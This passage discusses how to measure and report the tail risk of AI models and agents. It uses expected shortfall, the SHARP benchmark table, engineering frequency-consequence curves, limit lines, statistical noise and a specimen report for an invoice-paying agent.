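In 2024, Nitsure and colleagues proposed ranking language models by their average score in the worst share of cases, using tests for stochastic dominance. One model dominates another if its average score is at least as high for every share, from the very worst cases to all of them, so there is no need to choose a cutoff such as the worst 1% or 5%. Zhou reports that they argued the usual ranking, by how often a model beats others on average, rates risky models too highly. Their rankings differed from the usual one on a benchmark of general instructions and on toxicity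 benchmarks.

System C dominates system B by this test. C fails twice as often, but its average loss is lower in the worst 0.1% of tasks, the worst 1%, the worst 10% and every other share.

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, ranked 11 models by their answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three AI judges rated each answer from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. The method for combining the judges leans towards the most severe rating. Ratings of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 become 0.69, while their ordinary mean is 0.37. The four combined ratings, *h*₁ to *h*₄, then give one risk score for the answer:

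risk = −ln[(1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)(1 − *h*₃)(1 − *h*₄)]

An answer rated 0.5 for one kind of harm and zero for the other three scores 0.69, and an answer rated 0.5 for all four scores 2.77. A model's tail score is its expected shortfall at 95%, which is the average risk of the worst 5% of its answers (about 45 answers).

| Model | Mean risk | Mean risk in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 |
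| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.988 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 |

Ranking the 11 models by tail score instead of mean score only makes Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places, and their scores are close on both measures. Abhishek and colleagues report that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but their main results don't show this. In those results, any two models whose tail scores differ at least twofold also have means that differ at least 2.8-fold.

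The two columns together are more informative than either ranking. The worst 5% of answers account for about 53% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total risk but only 19% of Llama 3.1 405B's. Claude's risk is more concentrated than Llama's, so someone could examine the few answers responsible for much of it one by one.

All of these scores depend on the judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the three judges and also had the best result. The judges received the answers without the names of the models that wrote them, but a judge might still rate answers that resemble its own more favorably. A low score can also mean that a model refused to answer.

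### Frequency-consequence curves

The Princeton study bases its formula, probability times severity, on a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick about the definition of risk. But Kaplan and Garrick objected to reducing risk to that product, because it equates a rare disaster with frequent minor damage. They argued that describing a risk requires a whole curve of probability against severity.

Nuclear and industrial engineers use exceedance curves called frequency-consequence curves. One axis shows the size of an accident, often in deaths, and the other shows the expected number of accidents at least that large per year. Both axes are usually logarithmic. Engineers can't count nuclear disasters that have not happened, so they list the sequences of faults that could cause one and estimate the frequency and consequences of each. The height of the curve at 100 deaths is the combined frequency of all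 the sequences that would kill 100 people or more.

A limit line on the same graph marks the highest acceptable frequency for each size. The British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed one for reactors in 1967, based on how much radioactive iodine an accident would release. Many later lines have the form:

highest frequency of *N* or more deaths = *k*/*N*^*a*

If *a* is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. If *a* is 2, it must be 100 times as rare, which reflects a particular aversion to large disasters. The Dutch guideline for hazardous plants uses *a* = 2. It allows accidents that kill ten or more people once in 100,000 years, and accidents that kill 100 or more once in ten million years.

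Where to put the line is a political judgment. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is expected more than once in 5,000 years. The Dutch guideline for the same number of deaths is once in 2.5 million years, which is 500 times as strict. However, the British figure marks the point at which a risk becomes unacceptable, while the Dutch one guides planning decisions. Aviation uses steps instead of a line. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* describes how each class of hazard, from minor to catastrophic, has its own target probability, with the lowest for the most severe.

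A company could draw a similar line for AI agents. Suppose it allows at most 3,000,000/*x* failures costing *x* dollars or more per million tasks. That permits up to 30,000 failures of $100 or more and up to three of $1 million or more. A and C stay under the line, but B is far above it, with 100 failures of $1 million each.

The unit of exposure matters more for AI than for a chemical plant because AI use can grow so fast. A limit of three disasters per million tasks permits 3,000 disasters a year once an agent handles a billion tasks annually. A yearly limit would prevent this, but a company could then split one agent into ten products that each meet the limit.

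### Noise, gaming and false precision

Tail measures are noisy. In a test of 1,000 tasks, the 99.9% expected shortfall is the cost of the single worst task, so for B it would be either $100 or $1 million, never close to the true value of $100,090.

Publishing the number of failures at each level with an interval lets readers see this noise, though it does not remove it. One million-dollar failure in 1,000 tasks gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.003% to 0.56% for the true rate, so readers would know not to rely on the 0.1% estimate. Abhishek and colleagues deal with overlapping intervals by sorting models into tiers and not ranking models within a tier.

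Readers may also mistake an inconclusive comparison for a tie. To avoid this, Zhou treats two models' averages as equal only if the whole 95% interval for the difference lies within a tolerance chosen beforehand. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, with perhaps four and five violations respectively, would probably fail both this test and the usual test for a difference, so we wouldn't know which is safer on these tasks.

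Another objection is that developers can game the weights. In the Princeton score, a violation rated 8 counts half as much as one rated 8.1, so a small change in the judge's instructions could improve a model's result. As with lenient grading, the remedy is to set the weights, cutoffs and instructions before the test. Testers can then show how much these choices affect the result by repeating the calculation with other values, as Zhou did by halving and doubling the tolerances.

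Even with fixed weights, a developer can improve the score in whatever way is easiest. Suppose an agent commits the gravest violation in 1% of tasks and the mildest in another 4%, for a score of 0.98. The developer could raise this to 0.99 by eliminating only the mild violations. With a separate limit on the gravest violations, reducing the mild ones can't make up for them.

A test against such a limit needs three possible results: met, broken and not shown. If the test finds no failures but is too small to prove that the system meets the limit, the result is "not shown", and calling it a pass would repeat the mistake the limit was meant to prevent.

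A single number also looks more precise than the data justify. The gap between GPT-5.2's 0.968 and GPT-5.5's 0.962 is about what one medium violation in 78 runs would cause. But a company setting a budget needs a single figure for expected loss, and few buyers would study 15 curves to compare 15 models. It seems best to publish the number next to the counts used to calculate it, so that anyone who needs more detail can find it.

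### A specimen report

Suppose a large company tests an imaginary agent that pays suppliers' invoices. It expects the agent to handle 500,000 invoices a year. The main table of its report could look like this:

| Size of loss | Failures in 20,000 test tasks | Rate per million tasks | 95% range for a year of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss | 180 | 9,000 | 3,900 to 5,200 |
| $1,000 or more | 20 | 1,000 | 310 to 770 |
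| $100,000 or more | 2 | 100 | 6 to 180 |
| $1 million or more | 0 | Below 150 | 0 to 75 |

The bottom row uses the rule of three, since 3/20,000 is 150 per million. For harms without a price, such as leaked medical records, the rows could be severity levels instead of dollar amounts. The report would also need to explain where the numbers come from:

| Entry | What the company reports |
|---|---|
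| System | The tested version of the agent, which cannot pay more than $2 million on one invoice |
| Test tasks | 20,000 different invoices chosen at random from last year's, with one run each |
| Measure of severity | Money sent wrongly, before the bank recovers any of it |
| Grading | An AI judge checked every run, and people reviewed all 180 failures and 500 randomly chosen passes. They found no errors |
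| Average loss | $26 per task, of which two failures account for 77%. It includes no loss of $1 million or more, because the test produced none |
| Limit for the gravest level | At most one loss of $1 million or more per year, set before the test. Result: not shown |
| Assumptions | Next year's invoices resemble last year's, failures are independent, nobody tries to deceive the agent, and the underlying model does not change |

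The agent's pass rate is 99.1%, and no test run lost $1 million. Yet the results are compatible with 75 such losses a year. If these losses happened at the highest rate in the table and each cost the full $2 million, they would add $300 to the average loss per task, more than ten times the measured $26.

The grading adds further uncertainty. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 500 passes means the judge could still have missed failures in up to 0.6% of all passes, or about 120 runs. If one of those failures were a million-dollar loss, the zero in the main table would be wrong.

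The company would need about 1.5 million tasks without a failure at the most severe level to show that the agent meets its limit for that level. Lowering the maximum payment to less than $1 million and sending larger invoices to a person would be much cheaper, although smaller payments could still add up to $1 million.
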